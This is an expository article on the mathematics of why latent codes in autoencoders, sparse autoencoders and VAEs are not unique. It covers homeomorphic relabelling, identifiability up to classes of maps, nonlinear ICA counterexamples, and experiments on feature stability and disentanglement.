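# Non-uniqueness of disentangled and sparse latent representations in autoencoders

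## Autoencoders, latent codes and what it means for a code to be unique

An autoencoder is a machine-learning model that turns each input into a list of numbers, the latent code, and then rebuilds the input from that list alone. The encoder f maps an input x to its code z = f(x), and the decoder g maps the code to an estimate of the input, g(z). Training adjusts both functions to reduce the reconstruction error, which is usually the squared distance ‖x − g(f(x))‖² averaged over the data. Training doesn't specify a correct code for each input, so any code is acceptable if the decoder can reconstruct the input from it.

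Suppose the data are points in the plane that lie on or near the line x₂ = 2x₁. One number is enough to locate a point along the line, so an autoencoder can use the encoder f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the decoder g(z) = (z, 2z). It encodes (2, 4) as 2 and reconstructs it exactly. It also encodes (2, 5) as 2 but reconstructs it as (2, 4), with a squared error of 1. A second autoencoder could use x₁³ as its code and have its decoder take the cube root before applying g. It encodes both points as 8 and reconstructs them as the first autoencoder does. The two autoencoders produce the same output for every input even though their codes almost always differ, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either.

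Cubing is a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map onto its target whose inverse is also continuous. Such a map can stretch or bend the space of codes but cannot tear it or glue parts of it together. Squaring is not a homeomorphism, because it sends both (2, 4) and (−2, −4) to (4, 16), and no decoder could then tell them apart. Relabeling a code z means replacing it with h(z), where h is invertible, and having the decoder undo h before decoding as usual. We can relabel a code with any homeomorphism in this way without changing the reconstruction.

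### Disentangled and sparse codes

Some codes seem more useful than others even when they hold the same information. Suppose that each image in a dataset shows a blob on a black canvas, at horizontal position a and vertical position b. The code (a, b) is disentangled because each coordinate depends on exactly one factor of variation. The code (a + b, a − b) holds the same information, and a decoder can recover a as half the sum of its entries, but changing either factor alone changes both coordinates. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess et al., 2018) uses a softer definition, in which a coordinate is sensitive to one factor and "relatively invariant" to the others. The field has no single accepted formal definition, as *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) points out.

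Burgess and colleagues ran the blob case with a variational autoencoder (VAE). The encoder of a VAE outputs the mean and spread of a distribution for each coordinate, and training adds a penalty for the distance between that distribution and a standard bell curve. A β-VAE multiplies this penalty by β. The model used four coordinates to encode the two positions when β was 1, and two when β was 150.

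A sparse code has few non-zero coordinates for any one input. The set of non-zero coordinates is the code's support, their number is its L0, and the sum of their absolute values is its L1. The code (0, 2, 0, −1.5, 0) has the second and fourth coordinates as its support, an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3.5. Sparse codes usually go with a linear decoder, x ≈ Dz, in which the matrix D is the dictionary and each of its columns is an atom. The decoder multiplies each atom by its coordinate in the code z and adds the results. A dictionary with more atoms than the data has dimensions is overcomplete, and it allows more than one code for the same point. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the point (3, 4) can be rebuilt exactly from the code (3, 4, 0), with an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 7, or from the code (0, 0, 5), with an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 5.

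A sparse autoencoder (SAE) joins such a decoder to a simple encoder, typically one matrix multiplication followed by a rule that sets most coordinates to zero. Researchers train SAEs on a network's activations, the vectors that the network computes at an inner layer as it processes text or images. They usually do this because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using few of them at a time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 atoms, 32 for every dimension of the activations, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time.

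### The hope behind the penalties

Reconstruction error alone does not determine the code, so people add a penalty to the loss. For an SAE, the classic loss is ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the L1 norm of the code and λ sets the penalty's weight. This penalty distinguishes the two autoencoders of the line example. On the input (2, 4), the L1 norm is 2 for the plain code and 8 for the cubed code. But rescaling can shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Dividing the plain code by 1000 reduces its norm to 0.002, and the decoder can compensate by multiplying by 1000. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, describe this scaling ambiguity and the standard repairs, which are penalising large decoder weights, constraining their size, or replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest coordinates (TopK).

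A short code has practical merits, but the main reason for wanting one here is the hope that the simplest code that still reconstructs the data will have coordinates that correspond to things a person can name.

The hope that latent codes would be interpretable grew in stages. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", so that a few descriptors from a large set can describe any one image. They minimised reconstruction error plus a sparseness cost on 16 × 16 pixel patches of outdoor scenes, optimising the code for each patch instead of using an encoder. Most of the 192 learnt atoms were localised and oriented, much like the patterns that drive simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex. On artificial images made from known sparse components, the method recovered the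 components. Their stated aims were statistical independence and an efficient code for later processing; coordinates with names became a prominent aim with disentangled VAEs. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), a VAE with β = 4 had five coordinates that tracked the position, scale and rotation of a shape, while its other coordinates carried no information. Burgess and colleagues called disentangled codes "often interpretable", and *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) already treats interpretability as an "oft-stated motivation" for this work. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) extended the claim to language models, on the evidence that learnt features beat the baselines on automated interpretability scores, most clearly in the early layers. By then, there was also a stronger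 conjecture that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's "true features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trace this conjecture to Bricken and colleagues in 2023 and argue against it.

### Identifiable up to a class of maps

Whether a code is unique depends on which differences between codes count. A model is identifiable up to a class of maps if any two codes that satisfy all its requirements differ only by a map in that class. The smaller the class, the more precisely the requirements determine the code. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) calls a model strongly identifiable if the class contains only the identity map.

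Strong identifiability is rare and often unnecessary. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) uses a nested series of classes of transformations. Signed permutations reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, which is harmless because it is arbitrary whether horizontal position comes before vertical or runs left to right. Rigid maps add rotations and shifts, and a 45-degree rotation already mixes the blob's (a, b). Invertible linear maps add stretching and shearing, and homeomorphisms add bending. Real training never produces exactly the same function twice, so the definition also allows a tolerance ε. Two encoders f and f′ are equivalent if some h in the class brings h ∘ f′ within ε of f.

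Whether a leftover freedom matters depends on how the code will be used. Xi and Bloem-Reddy illustrate this with two laboratories that fit equivalent models to the same data. Suppose one has the plain code for the line and the other has the cubed code. Both set the code to 8 and decode it, as one might to test what a coordinate does. The plain model returns (8, 16) and the cubed model returns (2, 4), because the number 8 has no meaning of its own in either model. But the laboratories would agree about which of two inputs has the larger code, since cubing preserves order, and about whether the code is statistically independent of some other variable. A conclusion is safe if it is the same under every relabelling the model allows.

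### Stability, truth and interpretability

Discussions of "finding the features" tend to conflate three claims about a code. A code is stable if two training runs with different random seeds (the numbers that set the starting weights and data order) produce the same code, apart from some class of harmless differences. It is true if it matches the factors that generated the data, and interpretable if a person can say what each coordinate stands for. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues call stability statistical identifiability and truth structural identifiability. Neither definition includes interpretability, because it depends on the reader as well as the code.

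A toy example from Leask and colleagues shows that a code can be stable, readable or true without being all three. A network represents coloured shapes by adding a vector for the colour (red, green or blue) to a vector for the shape (circle, square or triangle). One dictionary has six atoms, one per colour and one per shape, and uses two for each input. Another has nine atoms, one per combination (such as "blue square"), and uses one for each input. Both reconstruct the vectors perfectly. The nine-atom code is sparser, so a sparsity penalty favours it whenever the dictionary has room. If every run produces the nine-atom code, the code is stable and readable but not true, because it does not match the six factors from which the network built its vectors. If some runs produce six atoms and others nine, every code is readable and some are true, but the method is not stable. If the six factors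 were instead properties for which nobody has a word, a code that recovered all six on every run would be stable and true but not readable.

If every run recovers the true factors, the runs agree with one another, so a method whose runs disagree cannot be recovering the true factors reliably. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, argue for studying stability on this basis, and because researchers can train a model twice and compare the results but have no access to the true concepts inside a real network. They require agreement on both the dictionary and the codes, and prove that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the codes. For example, two runs could both learn exactly the three atoms used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If each input may use up to two atoms, one encoder can write the point (3, 4) as (3, 4,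 0) and the other as (0, 0, 5).

Experiments have found each of these gaps. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions far more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. The true directions in real language-model activations are unknown, so there they used an automated interpretability score instead. SAEs with the atoms or the encoder weights fixed at or near random values scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The restricted SAEs still learnt their remaining weights, so this is evidence against the score as a test of whether an SAE has found the true directions, rather than proof that trained SAEs find nothing. *Automated Interpretability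 Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights, which have learnt nothing about language, scored about as well as SAEs trained on trained language models.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds and found that an average feature had roughly a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Stability was related to interpretability. Features that nearly always reappeared included 4.5 times as many with perfect explanation scores as features that almost never did, but some of the features that vanished also had sensible explanations. Earlier work on disentangled VAEs found similar instability. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models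 and reported that the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and that they could not identify the well-disentangled models without access to the true factors.

There may be no true latent factors to recover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, leaves this open when it asks whether SAEs recover the underlying features "if such features exist", and it therefore recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. Xi and Bloem-Reddy argue that anyone who speaks of recovering true latent factors must assume that the factors are real and that the model class contains the process that produced the data, and that data alone cannot confirm either assumption.

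A more tractable question for any proposal to make codes unique is which relabellings survive each added requirement. If reconstruction is the only requirement, all homeomorphisms survive. Xi and Bloem-Reddy give a rule for models that also specify how codes are distributed. If the permitted decoders are one-to-one and share the same range, a relabelling survives exactly when it turns one permitted decoder into another and one permitted distribution of codes into another.

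Two old models with linear decoders illustrate this rule. Factor analysis fixes the distribution of codes as an isotropic Gaussian. Rescaling a coordinate would change that distribution, but rotating the codes would not, so any rotation is allowed. Linear independent component analysis requires the coordinates to be independent and non-Gaussian, and otherwise leaves their distributions free. This rules out rotations that mix the coordinates but allows rescaling, so the codes are unique up to reordering and rescaling of their coordinates.

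## Why relabelling the latent space leaves reconstruction unchanged

Take any autoencoder, with encoder f and decoder g, and relabel its code with an invertible map h. The new encoder is f′ = h∘f, which applies f and then h, and the new decoder is g′ = g∘h⁻¹. For every input x,

- g′(f′(x)) = g′(h(f(x))), because f′ = h∘f;
- g′(h(f(x))) = g(h⁻¹(h(f(x)))), because g′ = g∘h⁻¹;
- g(h⁻¹(h(f(x)))) = g(f(x)), because h⁻¹ undoes h.

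These lines hold even when g(f(x)) doesn't equal x. The two autoencoders give the same output for every input, so they have the same error under any measure that depends only on the input and the output, whether squared, absolute or worst-case, on new data as well as training data. The cancellation doesn't require h to be continuous either. Continuity matters because networks with continuous activation functions compute continuous functions. If h is a homeomorphism, the new encoder and decoder are continuous whenever the old ones were.

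Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, use the same cancellation in a study of systems that change over time according to a known rule. They treat the standard autoencoder as the special case in which nothing changes, and conclude that its encoder is "essentially unconstrained".

For example, suppose the data are the points (u, v, uv) with u and v between −10 and 10, which form a saddle-shaped sheet in three dimensions. The encoder keeps the first two numbers, and the decoder is g(u, v) = (u, v, uv). The relabelling h(u, v) = (u + v³, v) has the inverse h⁻¹(s, t) = (s − t³, t), so the new decoder is g′(s, t) = (s − t³, t, (s − t³)t). The data point (2, 1, 2) has the old code (2, 1) and the new code (3, 1), and the new decoder returns (3 − 1, 1, (3 − 1) × 1) = (2, 1, 2). A point off the sheet, such as (2, 1, 5), also gets the codes (2, 1) and (3, 1). Both decoders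 return (2, 1, 2) for it, with a squared error of 9.

### The converse, for perfect reconstruction

Relabelling a code never makes it worse. But when reconstruction is imperfect, two codes can be equally good even if neither is a relabelling of the other. Suppose the data are spread evenly over the unit square and the code is a single number. One autoencoder encodes the horizontal position and always outputs ½ for the vertical one. Another encodes the vertical position and always outputs ½ for the horizontal one. Both have a mean squared error of 1/12, but neither code can be computed from the other, because each autoencoder discards the coordinate that the other keeps.

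Suppose two continuous autoencoders, (f, g) and (f′, g′), both reconstruct every point of the data set K exactly. The map h = f′∘g, defined on the set of codes f(K), decodes each code with the first autoencoder and encodes the result with the second.

- For any x in K, h(f(x)) = f′(g(f(x))) = f′(x), since g(f(x)) = x. So f′ = h∘f on K.
- Let k = f∘g′ on f′(K). Then k(h(f(x))) = k(f′(x)) = f(g′(f′(x))) = f(x), so k undoes h. Swapping the roles of the two autoencoders shows that h undoes k.
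- Both h and k are compositions of continuous maps, so h is a homeomorphism from f(K) to f′(K).
- Finally, g′(f′(x)) = x = g(f(x)) = g(h⁻¹(f′(x))), so g′ = g∘h⁻¹ on f′(K).

In the example, the first autoencoder decodes (2, 1) to (2, 1, 2), and the second encodes that point as (3, 1), which is h(2, 1). Decoding with the first model and encoding with the second recovers h for any two models that reconstruct perfectly, even if nobody knows how they came to differ.

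The theorem gives a homeomorphism between the two sets of codes, which need not extend to the rest of the latent space. Suppose K consists of two separate segments of a line, [0, 1] and [2, 3]. One encoder maps every point to itself. Another replaces x with 1 − x on the first segment and leaves the second unchanged. Both are continuous on K and allow perfect decoding, but no homeomorphism of the whole line flips only one segment, because a homeomorphism of the line must either increase everywhere or decrease everywhere. The two laboratories with the plain and cubed codes could agree on which of two inputs had the larger code, but laboratories whose data lie in separate clusters may not agree even on that.

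### Every embedding of the data has a decoder

An embedding of K is a homeomorphism from K onto its image in the latent space. If an autoencoder reconstructs K perfectly, its encoder must be an embedding, because the decoder is its continuous inverse on that image. *Least Volume Analysis* (2024) states this as a theorem. In *Autoencoding Dynamics*, Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) also prove the converse, that a perfect continuous autoencoder exists if K has an embedding into the latent space.

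Let e be any embedding of a compact set K ⊂ ℝⁿ into the latent space ℝˡ, where compact means that K is bounded and contains its boundary points. Continuous maps send compact sets to compact sets, so e(K) is compact and therefore closed. The inverse e⁻¹ maps each code in e(K) back to a data point in ℝⁿ, so it consists of n continuous real-valued functions on a closed set. Tietze's extension theorem extends each of these functions continuously to all of ℝˡ. Together they form a decoder g with g(e(x)) = x for every x in K. The same theorem extends e from K to all of ℝⁿ, so the encoder also accepts inputs outside the data. The valid codes for K are therefore exactly its embeddings.

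If the data space is compact, a continuous decoder can invert any continuous encoder that gives no two data points the same code. *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (2018) uses this fact, which can fail without compactness. For example, the map that wraps the interval [0, 2π) once around a circle is continuous and one-to-one, but its inverse jumps from nearly 2π to 0 where the ends meet, so no continuous decoder can invert it.

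Tietze's theorem guarantees that an extension exists but doesn't determine which one. Outside e(K), the decoder can take any values that join continuously with its values on the codes. So when a researcher edits a code to a value that no data point produces, the reconstruction error doesn't constrain the decoder's output there.

Some data sets can't be embedded in the chosen latent space. A circle can't be embedded in a line, for instance, so no continuous autoencoder with a single latent number can reconstruct a circle perfectly. Kvalheim and Sontag show that the average error can still be made arbitrarily small for any compact smooth data surface whose dimension equals that of the latent space. On the circle, an autoencoder can cut out a tiny arc, unroll the rest onto the line, and reconstruct badly only inside the arc. The cut can go anywhere. The points at 179° and 181° have nearby codes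 if the cut is at 0°, but their codes are 179 and −179 if it is at 180°. Both autoencoders have tiny average errors, but the map from one code to the other is discontinuous, so it isn't a homeomorphism. Nearly perfect reconstruction can therefore leave more freedom in the choice of codes than perfect reconstruction does.

### Which of these codes training reaches

These theorems describe the codes that achieve a given error. Training might reach only some of these codes, and if it always reached the same one, the others would matter little in practice.

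Training misses some valid codes. In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, Batson and colleagues (2021) trained autoencoders with two-dimensional latent spaces on points from a knotted circle in three-dimensional space. A perfect code exists because a knotted circle is homeomorphic to a plain one, but training got stuck at codes whose curve crossed itself. Changing the loss to prevent these crossings improved the results substantially. In *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them*, Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) saw a similar problem when they trained a VAE on images of an L-shaped block at different rotations. Its circular latent space matched the rotations exactly, but of the runs they illustrate from three random seeds, two ended with a figure-eight crossing and one reached the right shape. They also prove that training could not change the order of the codes around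 the circle if it moved the weights continuously and never merged two codes. Escaping a figure eight therefore depends on the finite jumps that real training takes.

The code is still not unique, because the random starting weights influence where training ends. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, retrained a model from scratch on gene activity data from cells. The clusters of cells were similar across runs, but the distances between them in the latent space changed significantly. A biologist who used these distances to measure how closely the cell types are related would have reached different conclusions from different runs.

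### What survives a relabelling

A homeomorphism preserves the properties of the set of codes that depend only on continuity, such as its dimension and its number of connected pieces. A ring of codes keeps its hole. But a homeomorphism between two sets of codes can turn a knotted ring into an unknotted one, because knotting depends on how the ring sits in the surrounding space.

Most of what people read off a latent code is not on that list. The sheet example shows how much a single smooth relabelling can change:

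| Property | Code (u, v) | Code (u + v³, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates that change when only v changes | 1 | 2 |
| Distance between the codes of (0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) | 2 | about 8.2 |
| Angle at (2, 1, 2) between the direction of changing u and that of changing v | 90° | about 18° |
| L0 of the code of (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Output after adding 1 to the second coordinate of the code of (2, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 4) | (−5, 2, −10) |

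The last row is relevant to a common way of showing that a model is disentangled. The researcher encodes an image, moves one coordinate of the code in steps, decodes each step and looks for a single change, such as a face turning. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that every such experiment gives the same result in two equivalent models only if the relabelling between them is a translation, which adds the same constant to every code. In the example, both codes have v as their second coordinate, but a step along it changes v alone in one model and also changes u from 2 to −5 in the other. Even when a coordinate equals a true factor, the result of moving it therefore depends on what the other coordinates hold fixed.

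Relabelling can also change the density, which is how concentrated the codes are around each value. This particular h preserves area, so each point keeps its density, but replacing u with u³ changes it. If u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value of u has a density of 1. The change-of-variables formula divides the density by the local stretching factor, which for u³ is 3u². The density becomes about 33 at the code for u = 0.1 and one third at the code for u = 1, so the first point is now a hundred times as dense as the second. Anyone who flags low-density codes as anomalies will flag different points depending on whether they use u or u³. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) makes this objection to density-based anomaly detection in general, and it holds even when the density estimate is exact.

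Distances and angles can be defined so that relabelling doesn't change them. Syrota and colleagues define the distance between two codes as the length of the shortest path between them, where each path is decoded and measured in the data space. In the example, the shortest decoded path from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0) is the straight segment between them, which has length 2. In the relabelled latent space, this path is the curve (v³, v), but its length measured through the decoder is still 2. Their proof also covers angles, areas and volumes. It requires the decoders to be smooth and one-to-one, to cover the same data surface, and to have derivatives that map no nonzero direction to zero. Relabelling leaves these quantities unchanged because they depend only on the data surface and the chosen way of measuring distance between data points. This helps a biologist who wants to compare cell types,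 but it doesn't determine the coordinate axes, which disentanglement and sparsity both depend on.

### Whether the decoder can absorb the inverse

The cancellation (g∘h⁻¹)∘(h∘f) = g∘f holds for any invertible h. It counts as an objection to a learned code only if training can choose h∘f as the encoder and g∘h⁻¹ as the decoder. If the encoder network cannot compute h∘f, or the decoder network cannot compute g∘h⁻¹, no training run can produce the relabelled code.

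The premise is close to true for large networks. Kvalheim and Sontag (2023), in *Why should autoencoders work?*, rely on the universal approximation theorem, which says that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a compact set as closely as we like if it has enough units. A big enough encoder and decoder can therefore absorb any homeomorphism with an arbitrarily small change in the reconstruction. Some relabellings need no approximation. A network built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can compute |v| exactly as ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), though it can't compute v³ exactly. The map (u, v) → (u + |v|, v) and its inverse (s, t) → (s − |t|, t) each take one extra hidden layer, and they entangle the coordinates just as the cubic map does.

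A network of fixed shape may have no room for the extra layer. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey et al., 2022) studies which linear relabellings can pass through a nonlinearity σ without one. An invertible matrix A passes through if there is an invertible matrix B such that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. The layer before σ can then absorb A, and the layer after it can absorb the inverse of B. Doubling a coordinate passes through a ReLU, because ReLU(2z) = 2ReLU(z). Flipping its sign doesn't, because ReLU sends both −1 and −2 to 0 but sends their flipped values to 1 and 2, and no matrix B can map 0 to both. For ReLU, the only matrices that pass through are those that reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a positive number (see the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, 2023).

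*Relative Representations* (2024) uses these symmetries to explain why networks with different starting weights learn similar codes. This explanation is incomplete, because the symmetries cover only weight changes that leave a network's output unchanged, and two trained networks with similar outputs may differ in other ways.

A linear decoder is a much stronger restriction. Suppose two autoencoders have decoder matrices D and D′ and give the same output for every input. If an input has the code z in the first and h(z) in the second, then D′h(z) = Dz. When the columns of D′ are linearly independent, we can solve this equation:

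h(z) = (D′ᵀD′)⁻¹D′ᵀD z.

The right-hand side is a fixed matrix times z, so h must be linear on the codes in use. If the codes of each autoencoder also span the latent space, that matrix is unique and invertible. This rules out the cubed code for the line x₂ = 2x₁, because its decoder has to take a cube root, which is not linear. But if the encoder is also linear, every invertible linear map remains possible. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) uses an encoder matrix B and a decoder matrix A, so the output is ABx. Since AB = (AC)(C⁻¹B) for every invertible matrix C, replacing A with AC and B with C⁻¹B leaves the output unchanged. C can be a rotation, so reconstruction still doesn't determine the latent axes.

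The condition on the columns of D′ fails for an overcomplete dictionary. In the earlier example with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the third atom equals 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second, so adding any multiple of (0.6, 0.8, −1) to a code leaves the output unchanged. One relabelling takes codes of the form (a, b, 0), with a and b non-negative, and moves weight onto the third atom by subtracting the largest multiple of this vector that leaves no coordinate negative. It sends (3, 4, 0) to (0, 0, 5) but leaves (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) unchanged. A linear map that fixed those two codes would also fix their sum, (3, 4, 0), so this relabelling is not linear. It is still continuous and invertible, and it uses the same dictionary.

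Whether the relabelling is available depends on the encoder. The new third coordinate is the smaller of a/0.6 and b/0.8. A single matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU can't compute it, because a ReLU applied to a linear function can only bend upwards, and the smaller of two quantities bends downwards. An encoder with one more layer can compute it, so two SAEs with the same dictionary may allow different codes if one has a deeper encoder.

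In the extreme case, we fix the decoder for the sheet at g(u, v) = (u, v, uv) and train only the encoder. The only code that then reconstructs the point (2, 1, 2) perfectly is (2, 1), because the relabelled code (3, 1) now decodes to (3, 1, 3). This agrees with the rule from Xi and Bloem-Reddy, in which the relabelling that turns one permitted decoder g_a into another, g_b, is g_b⁻¹∘g_a. When only one decoder is permitted, this relabelling is the identity. The reconstruction error is the same function whether the decoder is fixed or trained, so the non-uniqueness comes entirely from the freedom to change the decoder along with the code. To make a code unique, we have to limit that freedom or add a requirement on the codes that h would violate.

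## Why statistical independence does not pick out the disentangled code

One could also require the coordinates of the code to be statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. If the horizontal position a and the vertical position b of a blob vary independently from image to image, the code (a, b) meets this requirement. The code (a + b, a − b) may fail to meet it. For example, when a and b are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a sum close to 2 means that both are close to 1, so their difference must be close to 0. Independence then rules out this entangled code, but whether it rules out all entangled codes depends on how flexible the decoder is.

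### Linear mixtures

In linear independent component analysis (ICA), the data are x = As, where s is a vector of independent sources and A is an unknown invertible matrix. Comon proved in 1994 that independence then makes the code unique up to order and scale, unless two or more sources are Gaussian. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, restate the theorem and explain the exception. Two independent standard normal variables have a circular joint density, so every rotation of them gives another independent pair. The blob's position has a square density, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which each coordinate limits the range of the other, so the two are not independent.

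Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this guarantee disappears if x = f(s) for an arbitrary smooth invertible function f. They gave two ways to build false sources that are independent and explain the data perfectly but mix the true sources.

### Darmois's construction

Let x₁ and x₂ be Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.6. Among data points with the same x₁, the second variable is Gaussian with mean 0.6x₁ and standard deviation √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and define the code

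z₁ = Φ(x₁), z₂ = Φ((x₂ − 0.6x₁)/0.8).

Applying Φ to a standard normal variable gives a uniform one, so z₁ is uniform between 0 and 1. The quantity inside the second Φ is standard normal whatever the value of x₁, so z₂ is also uniform and is independent of z₁. No information is lost, because x₁ = Φ⁻¹(z₁) and x₂ = 0.6Φ⁻¹(z₁) + 0.8Φ⁻¹(z₂).

The data do not require us to start with x₁. Starting with x₂ gives the code Φ(x₂), Φ((x₁ − 0.6x₂)/0.8), whose coordinates are also uniform and independent. The data point (1, 0.6) has the code (0.841, 0.5) if we start with x₁ and (0.726, 0.788) if we start with x₂. The two codes differ by more than a reordering or rescaling, since each coordinate of either code depends on both coordinates of the other.

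Gaussian data are ambiguous even for linear ICA, so this example might look like the old exception again. But the construction works for any data with a density. The first coordinate is the probability that the first variable falls below its observed value, and each later coordinate is the same probability for the next variable, given the earlier ones. Suppose we observe x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b for the blob. Linear ICA recovers a and b, because neither is Gaussian. Darmois's construction gives, wherever a + b is at most 1,

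z₁ = (a + b)²/2, z₂ = a/(a + b),

with a mirror-image formula for the rest of the square. A blob at (0.2, 0.3) has the code (0.125, 0.4). Moving it right to (0.3, 0.3) changes the code to (0.18, 0.5), so both coordinates respond to a change in one factor. Yet z₁ and z₂ are exactly independent, just as a and b are.

### A rotation that depends on the radius

Hyvärinen and Pajunen's other construction starts from a code whose coordinates are already independent and mixes them. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal coordinates. The map rotates each code by the angle πr/2, where r is the code's distance from the origin. It turns (1, 0) by 90 degrees to (0, 1), and (2, 0) by 180 degrees to (−2, 0). The map is not linear, because a linear map that sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) would send (2, 0) to (0, 2). It is a homeomorphism, and rotating back by πr/2 undoes it.

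The distribution of codes does not change. At any given radius, a standard normal code is equally likely to point in every direction, so adding the same angle to all the codes at that radius leaves their directions evenly spread. The radius stays the same. The new coordinates are therefore also independent standard normals, but moving along the old horizontal axis traces a spiral in the new coordinates and changes both of them.

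Such a relabelling is a measure-preserving map, meaning that it moves individual codes but leaves their probability distribution unchanged. Such maps exist for other distributions too. For codes spread evenly over the unit square, we can rotate only the disc of radius ½ around the centre, by an angle of π(1 − 2r), where r is now the distance from the centre. The angle shrinks to zero at the edge of the disc, so the map joins continuously with the untouched corners. It sends (0.75, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.75), and because it preserves area, the codes remain evenly spread. Buchholz and colleagues give the general form of this map and point out that chaining such maps creates a vast family of false solutions. The map works even though the square as a whole is not symmetric under every rotation, so excluding Gaussian sources, which is enough in the linear case, doesn't help here.

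### The impossibility theorem

These constructions show that independent codes can be entangled. Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues adds that every independent code has infinitely many rivals in which everything is mixed with everything. With h for the relabelling, it reads as follows. Let z have d > 1 coordinates and a density that factorises, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)⋯p(z_d). Then there is an infinite family of bijective functions h, from the set of values that z can take to itself, such that

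- ∂hᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j; and
- P(z ≤ u) = P(h(z) ≤ u) for every u in that set.

Under the first condition, a small change in any original coordinate changes every new coordinate, except perhaps on a set of codes with probability zero. The second condition makes h measure-preserving.

The proof carries z to a distribution that has rotational symmetry, rotates it there and carries it back.

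1. Replace each coordinate with its cumulative probability, Fᵢ(u) = P(zᵢ ≤ uᵢ). The result is uniform on the unit cube, and its coordinates are still independent.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each coordinate, which gives independent standard normals.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries. The result is still a vector of independent standard normals, but each of its coordinates now depends on all the old ones.
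4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, so that the codes have their original distribution again.

The full map is h = F⁻¹∘Φ∘A∘Φ⁻¹∘F. Every step except multiplication by A acts on each coordinate separately, with a derivative that is non-zero almost everywhere, so by the chain rule ∂hᵢ/∂uⱼ is Aᵢⱼ times a non-zero number. To get infinitely many suitable matrices, Locatello and colleagues take A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector with first entry √α and all other entries equal, and α is any number between 0 and ½. In two dimensions, α = 0.2 gives the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). Apart from signs, this matrix relates the two Darmois codes above.

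Suppose that a decoder g turns codes z into data, and that h is an invertible map that mixes the coordinates of z without changing their joint distribution. A second model could draw its codes from the same distribution and decode them with g∘h⁻¹. Both models would produce the same distribution of data, so no amount of data could show which one was the source. A learned code that is disentangled with respect to one model's factors is entangled with respect to the other's. A method that uses only the data and doesn't restrict the decoder therefore can't guarantee a disentangled code.

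Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement requires inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) in both the model and the data, not that it is impossible in practice. Other researchers have restored identifiability by observing an extra variable, such as a class label or a time index. The theorem does not establish how often training ends at an entangled code, so we need experiments to find out.

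### The 2019 experiment

Locatello and colleagues trained the 12,000 or more models mentioned earlier using six methods, each a VAE with an added or modified penalty. They ran each method on seven data sets, at six penalty strengths and with 50 random seeds per setting. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates. The images were synthetic or otherwise simple and had known factors, so the researchers could use six metrics to score how well each code separated those factors.

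On average, method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the remaining 41%. A lucky seed was often enough for a model with a poor setting to outscore one with a better setting.

To test tuning, Locatello and colleagues took the settings that scored best on one seed and compared a model using them on a new seed with a model chosen at random. The model with the chosen settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time on the same data set and metric, but only 59.3% of the time on a different data set, and 54.9% when the metric changed as well. A researcher with unlabelled data faces conditions like those in the last two comparisons, or worse.

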